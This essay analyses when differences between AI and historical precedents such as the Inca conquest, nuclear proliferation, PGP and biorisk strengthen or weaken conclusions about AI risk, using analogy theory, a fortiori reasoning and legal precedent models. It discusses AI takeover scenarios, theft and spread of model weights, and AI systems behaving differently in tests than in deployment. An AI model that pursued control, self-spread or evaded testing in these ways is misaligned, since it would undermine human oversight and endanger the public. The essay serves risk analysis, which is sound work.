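# When a difference between AI and a precedent strengthens the case for risk

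## What is an argument from precedent about AI, and what can a difference do to it?

An argument from precedent about artificial intelligence draws a conclusion about what AI could do from something that has already happened, usually among people. Common precedents include conquests, coups and the replacement of workers by machines. For example, one person might point out that a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Inca Empire, which had millions of inhabitants, and conclude that a small force directed by an AI system might take control of a much larger society. A critic might reply that AI is nothing like a band of soldiers, because it has no horses or swords and consists of software on computers in a data centre.

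The critic is right about the facts, but it is less clear that they amount to an objection. Any AI system differs from Pizarro's men in hundreds of ways, and the critic has picked out a few without explaining why they should make a takeover less likely. Soldiers also need sleep and software does not, but that difference is no reason to think a takeover is less likely.

### The parts of the argument

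A comparison becomes an argument when someone uses it to support a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form. Two things are alike in certain known respects, one of them has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. In 1785, for example, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and concluded that they might well support life. In arguments about AI risk, the known case is the precedent, and the claim about danger that it is meant to support is the risk conclusion. The precedent and AI share some features, and a difference is a feature that only one of them has.

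The economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on the logic of analogy in 1921, added a category that matters a good deal here: features of the known case for which nobody yet knows whether the new case has a counterpart. The conquistadors wanted gold and power. Whether a future AI system would want anything comparable is an open question, so it belongs neither among the shared features nor among the differences, and people on both sides often put it where it suits them. For the exchange about the Inca Empire, the parts look like this:

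| Part | In the conquest argument |
|---|---|
| Precedent | The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire in the 1530s |
| Shared features | A force far smaller than its opponent, with some advantage in technology |
| Differences | The Spaniards were human beings; an AI system is software |
| Not yet known | Whether an AI system would seek control at all |
| Risk conclusion | An AI system could take control of a society much larger than the force at its command |

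How well a precedent supports the claim in the last row depends on how that claim is worded. Pima Open's *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments*, a chapter from an open logic textbook, gives the example of Alice, a student who earned an A in each of her four philosophy courses. Her record supports the prediction that she will pass a fifth course better than it supports the prediction that she will earn a fifth A, and it gives hardly any support to the prediction that Princeton will offer her a research fellowship. Similarly, one conquest gives some support to the claim that a small force can sometimes defeat a large one, but much less to the claim that an AI system will do so. Critics and advocates who have not settled which of these claims they are discussing tend to talk past each other.

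"Plausibly" is also somewhat ambiguous. It can mean that the conclusion has gained some probability, or only that it now deserves investigation. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noticed that a hollow charged shell has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravity inside it. He suggested that electric force, like gravity, weakens with the square of distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the analogy showed that this guess was worth taking seriously, and argues that putting a probability on it would miss the point. Much of the talk about conquistadors and AI seems to use analogy in this way. No one can derive a probability from the fall of Cuzco, but it does count against the claim that small forces never defeat empires.

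### What a difference can do

The critic's reply relies on an old idea. David Hume held that any departure from similarity between two cases reduces the evidence in proportion, and logic textbooks still teach that more differences make an analogy weaker. This works as a rule of thumb, but it isn't always true, and Alice's case shows why.

Suppose Alice's four earlier courses were all in the philosophy of mind and the new one is about ancient Greek philosophy. That difference weakens the prediction of another A, because skill in one subject may not carry over to the other. If the difference is instead that the new course meets in another building, the prediction is unchanged, since buildings do not affect grades. But if one professor taught the four earlier courses and the new one will be taught by a teaching assistant who is Alice's boyfriend, the difference makes an A more likely. Pima Open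 lists "more differences, weaker argument" as a general principle and gives the boyfriend case, which is the one that matters for AI, as an exception under the heading of relevance.

A difference between a precedent and AI can make a risk conclusion less likely for AI than it was for the precedent (a weakening difference), more likely (a strengthening difference), or equally likely (a neutral difference). When the relevant differences favour the conclusion on balance, the argument applies to AI a fortiori, or "with even greater reason".

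Which label fits a difference depends on the conclusion, so changing the conclusion can reverse the label. If the prediction were that Alice will learn a great deal of Greek philosophy, a teacher inclined to give her an A regardless would weaken it. The boyfriend also changes why an A is likely. Her earlier grades suggest that she is good at philosophy, but his presence would help her even if she were not, so the prediction of an A becomes stronger while the precedent does less to support it. Similarly, when people say that AI is more dangerous than its precedents, those precedents may do less to support the prediction of harm.

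Law, where precedents have official standing, shows more clearly which differences matter. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could foresee the harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents beforehand. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to fall, although a lift is very unlike a bottle of ginger beer. But when a defective crane injured a workman, the principle did not apply, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The crane resembles the lift far more than the lift resembles the bottle, but each outcome depended on whether the reason behind the original ruling still held.

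Differences can also strengthen arguments from precedent in science. In 1993 Christopher McKay pointed out that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist, or might once have existed, on Mars. The lakes give more support to the idea of life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than to the idea of life there now, even though present-day Mars is bitterly cold and therefore more like Antarctica. Ancient Mars was probably warmer, and cold hinders life. Because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold, this difference strengthens the case for ancient life.

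### Three differences that recur

People who compare AI with human conquerors, plotters and workers repeatedly point to its speed, its ability to be copied and its ability to do without human cooperation. Present systems have each of these features only to a degree.

**Speed** is how fast a system gets through a piece of mental work compared with a person. Chatbots write text quickly, but that is different from finishing a job quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts human thinking at around 380 words a minute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, has a leading company running its systems at 500 words a second by the end of 2027, which it estimates is about 50 times human speed. (On Epoch's lower figure for people, the ratio would be nearer 80.) That forecast is about systems that did not exist when it was made. Thinking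 faster also leaves many things at their old pace. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, conceded that even a self-improving AI could not learn early what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

**Copyability** is the ability to run as many identical instances of a trained AI system as available computing power allows. Once a company has trained a model, it can start another instance without training it again. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at any one time on a single internal platform alone at Anthropic in August 2026.

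The height of the limit is very uncertain. To estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5 model, Epoch AI's researchers divided the amount of text the model produces in a day by the amount that corresponds to one person's working day. They calculated the latter in two ways, from the speed of human thought and from the amount of text GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people about an hour. Combining the results gave roughly 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. The researchers call their figure speculative and stress that these workers cannot do everything a person can. The limit also changes as companies add computing power, which Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis that OpenAI quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.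 But demand for computing power seems to be growing faster than the supply, according to a May 2026 piece listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a company that wants more copies for one purpose may have to take them from another.

**Doing without human cooperation** means reaching a result without people who choose to help, obey or keep working. A general needs soldiers who follow orders, and a factory owner needs workers who turn up. This is broader than the "autonomy" that AI companies advertise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents, uses "autonomy" only for automation without a human in the loop, and expressly not to mean that a system has a will of its own. An agent can be autonomous in that sense and still depend on the people who run the power station.

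Even in the narrower sense, present systems still depend on people, though less each year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint notes that Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operates fully on its own.

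OpenAI's account of its own laboratory, *Research acceleration* (2026), points the same way. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that people also "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". These are the companies' own measurements, and both companies have an interest in looking capable and careful. Outside the laboratories, Anthropic's study of its coding tool found that the agent does more good work the more its user understands the subject. All of this evidence concerns help with particular tasks, so we can infer little from it about whether an AI system could get by if people in general refused to help it.

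### Alarming and reassuring precedents

The precedents so far have been alarming ones, which people cite as warnings because they ended badly for somebody. Reassuring precedents ended well, and people cite them as reasons not to worry. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers with far better weapons and ships, but it modernised and kept its independence. Machines took over much farm work and weaving, but later generations found other jobs. A single episode can support either side, depending on where the speaker stops the story. Most handloom weavers did not find better work, though their grandchildren did.

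When a precedent is reassuring, it is the worried person who says "but AI is different", and the difference has to be weighed against the conclusion that things will turn out well. A difference that weakens this conclusion removes a reason for calm without supplying a reason for alarm, just as learning that a bridge was never inspected does not show that it will fall.

People have compared AI to so many things that anyone can find a comparison they like. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies, a list its author does not claim is complete, and describes cases in which the choice of analogy shaped internet policy and AI law. A person who starts from a favourite precedent and accepts only the differences that suit it can reach almost any conclusion. To avoid this, those who raise the alarm and those who dismiss it have to judge differences by the same standard. For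 each precedent and each stated conclusion, they need to settle when "but AI is different" counts against a risk conclusion and when it counts in its favour.

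## When does a conclusion carry over with even greater force?

The idea that a difference between two cases can strengthen a conclusion goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which gives two examples. If even the gods do not know everything, then human beings certainly don't. And a man who strikes his father will strike his neighbours too, since people are more reluctant to hit their fathers. ICAR's *A fortiori, “for a stronger reason”*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation from a French linguistics laboratory, applies the second example to a police investigation. If somebody has assaulted a villager, and everyone knows that a man in the neighbourhood beats his father, the police have a reason to question him, though nobody has shown that he did it.

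The inferences in the two examples go in opposite directions. The gods lack knowledge that they are more likely to have than we are, so we lack it too. A man who beats his father does something people seldom do, so he will also beat his neighbours, which people do more readily. Neither inference works in reverse, because human ignorance doesn't show that the gods are ignorant, and a man who hits his neighbours may never hit his father. Martinjak and Pruś (2025), in *A Refined Concept of A Fortiori Arguments for Argumentation Theory*, credit Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, with noticing this.

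Arguments from an alarming precedent follow the pattern of the father-beater, in which something that happened under poor conditions should also happen under better ones. An argument from a failed coup has to follow the pattern of the gods, in which something that didn't happen under good conditions shouldn't happen under worse ones. An AI system must therefore have fewer advantages than the plotters had for their failure to support the prediction that its attempt would fail too.

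Jewish and Muslim scholars built the same reasoning into the interpretation of scripture. Its Hebrew name is *qal va-homer*, from the words for "minor" and "major", and it comes first among the thirteen interpretive rules of Rabbi Ishmael. One use of it concerns whether to make the Passover sacrifice when the festival falls on the Sabbath, a day on which religious law forbids many activities. Priests made the daily offering even on the Sabbath. Neglecting the daily offering brought no penalty, but neglecting the Passover sacrifice brought a severe one, so the Passover sacrifice is the weightier duty. If the lighter duty overrides the Sabbath restrictions, the heavier one must too.

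Muslim jurists use an equivalent form of argument, *bi-l-awla*. A verse in Surah 17 of the Quran forbids children to say "pfff" to their parents. Jurists conclude that children may not insult or hit them either, because the verse forbids even the mildest disrespect and these acts are worse.

Modern judges also argue this way, whether or not they use the term "a fortiori". In 2014 the UK Supreme Court considered whether the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights applied to the referendum on Scottish independence. Lord Kerr, who thought that it did, asked why voting for a form of government should be less important than voting for a representative. d'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, gives this as a good example, but warns that courts also misuse the label. In another British case, the Court of Appeal held that a group of men owned their sperm samples and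 so, "a fortiori", had the lesser rights needed to place the samples in someone else's keeping. But ownership already includes those rights, so the argument involved no comparison between two cases.

Some legal systems restrict a fortiori arguments when a person's liberty is at stake. As Marraud (2014) points out in *Argumentos a fortiori*, the Mexican constitution prohibits judges from imposing a criminal penalty by analogy or a fortiori.

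### Why the inference works

Suppose someone says of a friend, "He does not touch cider, so he will certainly refuse whisky." D'Almeida uses a remark like this to show how much such arguments leave unstated. The speaker must be assuming that the friend refuses cider because of its alcohol. Alcohol content comes in degrees, and there must be some level at or above which the friend refuses any drink. Cider reaches that level and whisky contains more alcohol, so he will refuse whisky too. We can draw this conclusion without knowing the exact level.

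D'Almeida argues that once someone spells out these assumptions, the argument is deductively valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Martinjak and Pruś disagree. They think a fortiori arguments can be good and still have exceptions, as when a weaker man lifts more than a stronger one because he has had special training.

This dispute matters less than it might seem. Suppose the friend turns out to be allergic to apples. D'Almeida would say that the premise about alcohol was false, and Martinjak and Pruś would say that the inference had met an exception. Either way, the prediction about whisky is no longer supported, and both sides could have found this out by asking why he refuses cider. "The conquistadors managed it, so an AI system certainly could" also relies on an unstated premise, about why the conquistadors managed it. However, the valid form of the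 deductive version can make a doubtful premise look safer than it is.

Theorists also disagree about whether a fortiori arguments are a kind of analogy, and this matters more in practice because it affects which objections are relevant. Martinjak and Pruś say that they are. Both forms compare two things, but an ordinary analogy treats them as alike, while an a fortiori argument ranks one above the other on some property. Marraud considers the two forms related. Each transfers the strength of one argument to another, but someone arguing from analogy claims that the two arguments are about equally strong, while someone arguing a fortiori claims that the new one is stronger. Marraud also discusses the legal theorist Giovanni Tarello, who held that a fortiori arguments in law rest on the reason for a rule, not on resemblance.

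The argument about the friend depends on whisky being stronger than cider, so this difference supports the conclusion. Hume would be right that every difference weakens the argument only if it rested on resemblance, so Tarello's view seems better here. Still, treating the form as an analogy usefully reminds people to ask whether anything else about the new case bears on the conclusion. The friend might, for example, make an exception for the whisky that his father-in-law distils.

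### Horty's result model

The cider argument depends on one property, but court cases usually depend on several, some favouring one party and some the other. The philosopher John Horty defined a fortiori reasoning for such cases. His account, known as the result model, grew out of research on AI and law that often uses trade secret disputes as examples.

In the model, a case consists of factors and an outcome. A factor is a legally relevant fact that is either present or absent and that always favours the same side. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, who restate Horty's theory in formal logic, use these six:

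| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| p1: the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff | d1: the information is obtainable elsewhere |
| p2: the plaintiff had taken security measures | d2: people can work out the secret by taking the product apart |
| p3: the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees | d3: the plaintiff had voluntarily told outsiders |

Suppose a court hears a case in which factors p1 and p2 favor the plaintiff and d1 and d2 favor the defendant, and it finds for the plaintiff. The court has then ranked p1 and p2 together above d1 and d2 together. We don't learn how much any single factor is worth, and we don't need to know that to use the model.

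A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case when the new case keeps every factor that favoured the winner and adds no factor against the winner. In symbols, let F be the set of factors for the winning side in the precedent and A the set of factors against it, and let F′ and A′ be the corresponding sets in the new case. The precedent forces the outcome if F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A, that is, if F′ contains everything in F, and A′ contains nothing that is missing from A. Here are three new cases to compare with the precedent:

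| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | p1, p2 | d1, d2 | The plaintiff won |
| Bribery, fewer defences | p1, p2, p3 | d1 | The plaintiff must win |
| Bribery and disclosure | p1, p2, p3 | d1, d2, d3 | The court may decide either way |
| Bribery, no security | p1, p3 | d1 | The court may decide either way |

In the case with bribery and fewer defences, a judge who found for the defendant would be ranking d1 alone above p1, p2 and p3 together. If d1 outweighs all three, then d1 and d2 together must outweigh p1 and p2, but the earlier court held the opposite. So the judge must find for the plaintiff to avoid contradicting the precedent.

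The precedent does not settle the case with bribery and disclosure, although the plaintiff has gained a factor there too. A judge could rank d1, d2 and d3 above p1, p2 and p3 and find for the defendant without contradicting the precedent, because the disclosure to outsiders may have tipped the balance. Finding for the plaintiff would also be compatible with it. A bribe may more than make up for a disclosure, but the earlier court did not weigh either of them.

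In the last case the plaintiff has lost a factor, and the model does not allow other differences to offset that loss, even though bribery may seem much worse than poor security and the defendant has one defence fewer. The plaintiff may still win, but the precedent alone no longer guarantees it.

Lawyers "distinguish" a precedent by pointing out a difference between it and the current case. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) include a "polarity premise" in this move, the claim that the difference weakens the other side's case. They include it because a difference can also strengthen that case. If a defendant had bribed someone, their lawyer would help the plaintiff by pointing out that nobody in the precedent had. The critic who replies that AI has no horses or swords leaves out this premise, because they haven't argued that the difference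 weakens the case for risk.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson also describe how the other side can answer. They take a real precedent in which a company had taken security measures and the court accepted that it had kept its secret. They then imagine a company that took such measures but also told outsiders the secret. Its opponent distinguishes the precedent by pointing to the outsiders, and the company replies that it restricted what they could pass on. The court has to decide for itself whether this restriction is enough to cancel out the company's disclosure.

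In another of Horty's accounts, the reason model, the judge's stated reason matters. Suppose the court in the precedent had said it found for the plaintiff because of the deception. Then p1 alone outranks d1 and d2, and the plaintiff in the case without security measures must win after all, since p1 is still present and only d1 favours the defendant. A stated reason therefore lets a precedent decide more cases. Past events come without stated reasons, so someone who says the Spaniards defeated the Inca Empire because of their steel weapons is supplying the reason himself, and also claiming that their other advantages did not matter.

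### Features that come in degrees

Speed, numbers and computing power vary by degree. HYPO, an early computer program for reasoning about legal cases, treated features of this kind as dimensions, which are ranges of values that increasingly favour one side. The number of outsiders who know a secret is one example, since each further disclosure helps the defendant. Horty extended the result model to dimensions in 2019, and *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* adapts the test for whether a precedent forces an outcome so that it works with his extension.

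Much as before, the new case must be at least as favourable to the winner on every dimension. Suppose a plaintiff won after telling five outsiders and spending £10,000 on security. A plaintiff who told three outsiders and spent £20,000 must win too. But a plaintiff who told six outsiders and spent a million pounds is not guaranteed to win, because that case is slightly worse on one dimension. The cider argument is the simplest version of this rule, with alcohol as the only dimension.

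The rule is much harder to meet when many features matter. Suppose ten features matter, and on each one the new case has an independent, even chance of being at least as favourable as the precedent. Then only about one new case in a thousand (1 in 2 to the power of 10) would meet the condition on all ten. So the more fully someone describes a precedent, the fewer a fortiori arguments it will support. Arguments of this kind about AI often look strong because the person making them has described only two or three features of the precedent.

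The rule also assumes that every dimension is monotone, meaning that more of the feature always moves the outcome in the same direction. Martinjak and Pruś give an example in which this fails. Barbara is taller than Josephine and is only of medium height, but it doesn't follow that Josephine is of medium height "all the more". Medium height has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and Josephine may fall below it. Marraud likewise notes that two scales can rise together up to some threshold and then move in opposite directions.

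### What the argument requires

Anyone who wants to argue a fortiori from a precedent to AI has to meet three requirements.

People must agree on the direction of each feature. Horty's model takes the directions as given, which is reasonable in a trade secrets dispute, since hardly anyone would say that bribing an employee helps the defendant's case. Directions are much less clear for AI, so how to establish them is a separate question. For example, an attacker without a body cannot be shot, but it cannot open a door either, and people disagree about whether lacking a body helps or hurts its chances overall.

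An a fortiori argument also requires that no difference weaken the support for the conclusion. If the new situation adds even one factor against the conclusion, or lacks one that favoured it, the a fortiori argument fails, however many other differences strengthen that support. There may still be a good ordinary argument from analogy, but someone then has to weigh the differences against each other.

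The description of the precedent must also be correct. Suppose five hundred soldiers seize a capital after the palace guard secretly agreed to let them in. If a historian leaves out the guard, five hundred soldiers seem to have been enough. Someone may then argue that an attacker with the same numbers and faster planning would be even more likely to succeed, although this attacker lacks what was probably the deciding factor. Comparing the attacker with the soldiers feature by feature would not reveal the mistake, because the list of features leaves out the guard's help. An omission can also make the precedent look weaker than it is, for example if the historian leaves out a storm that kept half the soldiers away.

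### Binding precedents and past events

If all three requirements are met, a court must accept the conclusion, because courts have to respect earlier decisions. The judges who ranked p1 and p2 above d1 and d2 settled that ranking for the courts below them, even if the ranking was unwise.

Even in law, comparing the facts doesn't always settle a case, because precedents can conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example. One plaintiff wins although he told outsiders his secret and people could work it out from the product. The only factor in his favour is that he took security measures. A second plaintiff also took security measures, and the defendant used deception. The only factor against him is that people could work out the secret from the product, so by the first decision he should have won, but he loses.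 In a third plaintiff's case, all four factors are present. Under the result model, the first decision requires that he win and the second that he lose.

The factors alone cannot settle the matter, so judges look at which court decided each case and when. As a rule, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. In England and Wales, decisions of the county courts, at the bottom of the hierarchy, set no binding precedent, and a higher court can overrule a lower one.

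Two past events cannot contradict each other, so history has no need for a higher court to reconcile them. Two expeditions may have the same number of men and the same weapons, yet one conquers a city while the other loses its commander to a fever. Even a better-equipped expedition may fail where a worse-equipped one succeeded, because of luck or some feature that nobody recorded. A court's decision fixes how later courts must rank the factors, but the outcome of an expedition is only evidence of how likely that outcome was.

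An a fortiori argument from history establishes only a lower bound on the probability that an AI system's attempt would succeed. Let q be the chance that an attempt with the features of the precedent succeeds, and let q′ be the chance for an attempt by an AI system. If every relevant feature is at least as favourable to success in the AI case, then q′ ≥ q. For example, if attempts like the precedent succeed one time in ten, the AI system's chance is at least 10%, but it could be 11% or 90%. Both probabilities assume that an attempt is made, so the inequality does not establish how likely an AI system is to make one.

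The floor is only as reliable as the estimate of q, and one famous success is a poor basis for that estimate. If s out of n attempts have succeeded, and we had no idea of the success rate beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success in one attempt gives 2/3. If we then learn that nine similar expeditions failed, the estimate falls to 2/12, or 1/6. People tell stories about expeditions that brought down an empire more often than about ones that failed, so anyone who starts from the famous case will probably set the floor too high.

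One success is enough for the more modest conclusion that a small force can defeat a large society, since it shows that q, and therefore q′, is above zero. Forecasts and policies usually need a stronger conclusion, which requires counting the failures too.

Either way, the inequality holds only if each difference raises the chances or leaves them unchanged. Judges can make deception count in the plaintiff's favour by ruling that it does, but whether thinking faster helps a small force take a city doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

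## How can one tell which way a difference cuts?

A difference such as speed can strengthen or weaken the case for risk, depending on what it would change. It strengthens a risk conclusion if changing only that feature, from the precedent's value to AI's, would make the conclusion more likely to be true.

Let p(x) be the probability of the conclusion in a situation exactly like the precedent except that the feature has value x. If the feature had value a in the precedent and has value b for AI, the difference strengthens the conclusion when p(b) > p(a) and weakens it when p(b) < p(a).

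Changing only one feature of a precedent still means including the effects of that change. Suppose the precedent is the spread of nuclear weapons and the feature is copyability. We then have to imagine a world in which anyone who held one warhead could make more for the price of some electricity. Copyability would lead more governments to own warheads and their armies to make different plans, so we include those changes. But each explosion would be as powerful as before, and warheads would not have aims of their own. Someone who imagines a warhead that copies itself and also chooses its targets has changed two features, and may attribute the effects of both to copyability.

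Whether a difference strengthens the case for risk can also depend on what else is different. Companies store a trained AI system as a file of numbers, called its weights. A thief who copies that file gains a great deal if he has a data centre and very little if he has only a laptop. Copyability may therefore seem irrelevant to the risk when we add it to a precedent in which the attackers have no computers, but seem to increase the risk when we add the computers too. It helps to consider both the precedent with the feature and AI without it. If the two checks give different answers, the feature has that effect only in combination with some other feature, which whoever is making the argument should name.

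Epidemiologists have a stricter standard for putting plus and minus signs on the arrows in causal diagrams, which run from causes to effects. According to *Causal Diagrams*, an arrow gets a plus sign only if raising the cause would raise the effect or leave it unchanged, whatever the values of the effect's other causes. An arrow that meets neither this condition nor the matching one for a minus sign gets no sign. Horty assumes that every factor has a sign, but few features of AI would get one by this standard.

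### A test in six steps

To apply the definition to a particular difference, one can work through these steps:

1. Write the conclusion as one sentence.
2. Name the mechanism, the chain of causes by which the precedent came to its outcome.
3. Imagine the precedent with more of the feature, and follow the change along that chain.
4. Look for past cases that vary in the feature, and see whether the outcome varies with it.
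5. Trace every other path by which the feature acts on the conclusion.
6. Say in advance what evidence would reverse the verdict.

Writing down the conclusion first keeps it from shifting while people argue about the differences. "AI is dangerous" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a difference strengthens or weakens it. "Someone who stole an AI system could have it running in ten countries within a month" is specific enough, because we can ask whether a difference would help or hinder the thief.

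Imagining the precedent with more of the feature is the least reliable step, since people tend to picture what they already expect. Past cases provide a check, but they can mislead too. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a guide to rating medical evidence, describes several studies in which people who drank more coffee had pancreatic cancer more often. The actual cause was smoking, and the more people smoked, the more coffee they drank. Similarly, if weapons that are easy to copy have spread further than others, the reason may be that they were also cheap or easy to hide. The most useful past cases are weapons that were alike in price and ease of hiding but differed in how easily people could copy them.

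We find the sign of each of the other paths by multiplying the signs of its arrows. Copyability lets developers run more tests (plus), more tests leave fewer faults undiscovered (minus), and undiscovered faults make accidents more likely (plus). A plus times a minus times a plus is a minus, so along this path copyability makes accidents less likely. *Causal Diagrams* adds that if one arrow on a path has no sign, the path has none either. When two paths have opposite signs, we have to estimate how strong each one is to find the overall effect.

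The last step is there because inconvenient evidence is easy to explain away after it arrives. Someone who says that copyability helps thieves should be able to describe a finding that would make them withdraw the claim. If they can't, they probably didn't base the claim on evidence about copyability.

### Copyability and the nuclear comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared an AI takeover with nuclear war: "It's like nuclear weapons. If there's a nuclear war, we all lose." Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, includes the remark in a list of comparisons that people make about AI. Hinton's point was that nobody would come out ahead. Copyability has hardly any bearing on that, because a takeover that harmed everyone would harm them whether the system ran as one copy or as a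 million. But people also use the nuclear comparison to support other conclusions, and for several of those copyability matters a great deal:

| Conclusion | What copyability does to it | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous AI system could spread out of control | Strengthens it | Evidence that such a system needs more chips than a thief could gather unnoticed |
| A treaty could contain AI as treaties contained warheads | Weakens it | A reliable way to count chips and check what they are running |
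| Developers could find a dangerous fault before releasing a system | Strengthens it | Evidence that systems behave differently in tests than in use |

Nuclear weapons spread slowly because building a bomb took more than knowing how. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project but did not test its own bomb until 1949, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. It could have skipped that stage if its spies had been able to copy a finished warhead. Someone who copies an AI model's weights still needs computers to run the model but does not have to repeat the training. Because AI is easier to copy, a slow stage disappears, which strengthens the conclusion that a dangerous system could spread out of control.

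Encryption software is a precedent closer to AI on this feature. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program, at a time when American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Copies soon reached other countries, and a criminal investigation of Zimmermann lasting about three years did not bring them back, which fits the verdict. However, PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the most capable AI models run in data centres. A thief would need similar computing power to run a stolen model, so it would probably spread more slowly than PGP did.

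Nuclear treaties are a reassuring precedent, but the ease of copying AI makes them less reassuring. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check those states' stocks of nuclear material against their records. The inspectors use a threshold of about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. This works because every warhead needs scarce material that takes a large plant to produce. If a government could make a warhead by copying a file, even a complete count of its warheads could be badly out of date a day later.

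Copies of an AI system still need chips, though, and a treaty could limit those instead. Chips are physical objects, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The ease of copying AI systems is therefore a strong objection to a treaty that limits their number, but a much weaker one to a treaty that limits the hardware they run on. Either treaty would "contain AI", so anyone judging which way the difference cuts has to specify which treaty they mean.

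Biological weapons can be copied too, because anyone with a small sample of a pathogen can grow more. A 1972 treaty banned them but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. That suggests copyable weapons are hard to police. Yet states have rarely used biological weapons since. Armies also found them unreliable on a battlefield, so we can't tell how much of this restraint came from the treaty and how much from a lack of interest.

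Critics of the case for AI risk could reasonably point to testing. Each of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 destroyed the device being tested. Developers of an AI system can run thousands of copies through simulated emergencies at the same time, and because the copies are identical, what they learn from one applies to the others. This makes them more likely to find a dangerous fault before release.

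But David Manheim, a researcher who has written about biological and AI risk, argued in 2024 that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and that even deployment is a poor check on later misuse. If he is right, more test runs do not reliably mean fewer undiscovered faults, and we can't tell from this path whether the difference raises or lowers risk. Identical copies also share any fault that the tests miss, so a failure that would have been confined to a single machine could happen in many places at once.

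### The debate over biorisk

Manheim's remark comes from an argument he started on an online forum in May 2024. People who work on AI policy often compare AI with biorisk, the danger from natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim wrote that the differences between the two were "much more compelling than the analogies".

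He gave three groups of differences. First, pathogens attack bodies, which hardly change and which researchers understand better every year, whereas AI could also do harm through computer systems, governments, infrastructure and economies. Second, health systems have decades of experience with epidemics and spend trillions of dollars a year, while he estimated that no more than a few thousand people, with a few tens of millions of dollars, were managing the risks of AI. Third, countries have mandatory standards for reporting diseases, and laboratories have clear standards for handling pathogens. The requirements to follow the laboratory standards are weak, and people often ignore them, but researchers generally agree with such precautions because their own safety is at stake. AI developers had no comparable standards and no body to report incidents to, and many AI researchers opposed introducing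 safeguards.

Some readers disputed the facts. One said that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. Manheim answered that crops and animals resemble human bodies in the relevant respects, and that immunologists at least have accepted methods for finding answers, though slow and expensive ones. These objections matter for direction because a difference that is smaller than it looked also has a smaller effect. The difference in standards also shrinks as governments adopt reporting rules for AI.

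The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more basic objection, that Manheim seemed to be adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to score how comparable AI and biorisk are overall. Byrnes thinks no such score exists, because a difference may or may not invalidate the particular point someone is making with the comparison. He and Manheim, for example, are much alike if the topic is animal anatomy and probably quite different if it is taste in films. It makes no sense to ask whether their similarities are more compelling than their differences without naming a topic.

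Byrnes also imagined two conversations in which someone would misuse the post. In one, a person worries that the world might neglect its defences against AI even after a serious warning, and cites the response to COVID-19. In the other, a person claims that spreading knowledge is always good, so a company should publish even a superintelligent AI system for anyone to run. Another asks whether it would be good to publish a recipe for a new pandemic that anyone could follow at home. Each time, the reply is that biorisk is nothing like AI and that Manheim has explained why.

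Under the test, each reply fails for a different reason. In the conversation about COVID-19, one of Manheim's own differences supports the worried person's case. If governments neglect a danger for which they already have agencies, budgets and reporting rules, they will probably neglect one for which they have none. AI companies are rich, however, and may pay for some of the defences themselves, which would weaken this argument. In the conversation about publishing, the direction of the difference does not matter, because the claim was that spreading knowledge is always good, and a single counterexample refutes that claim however little it resembles AI.

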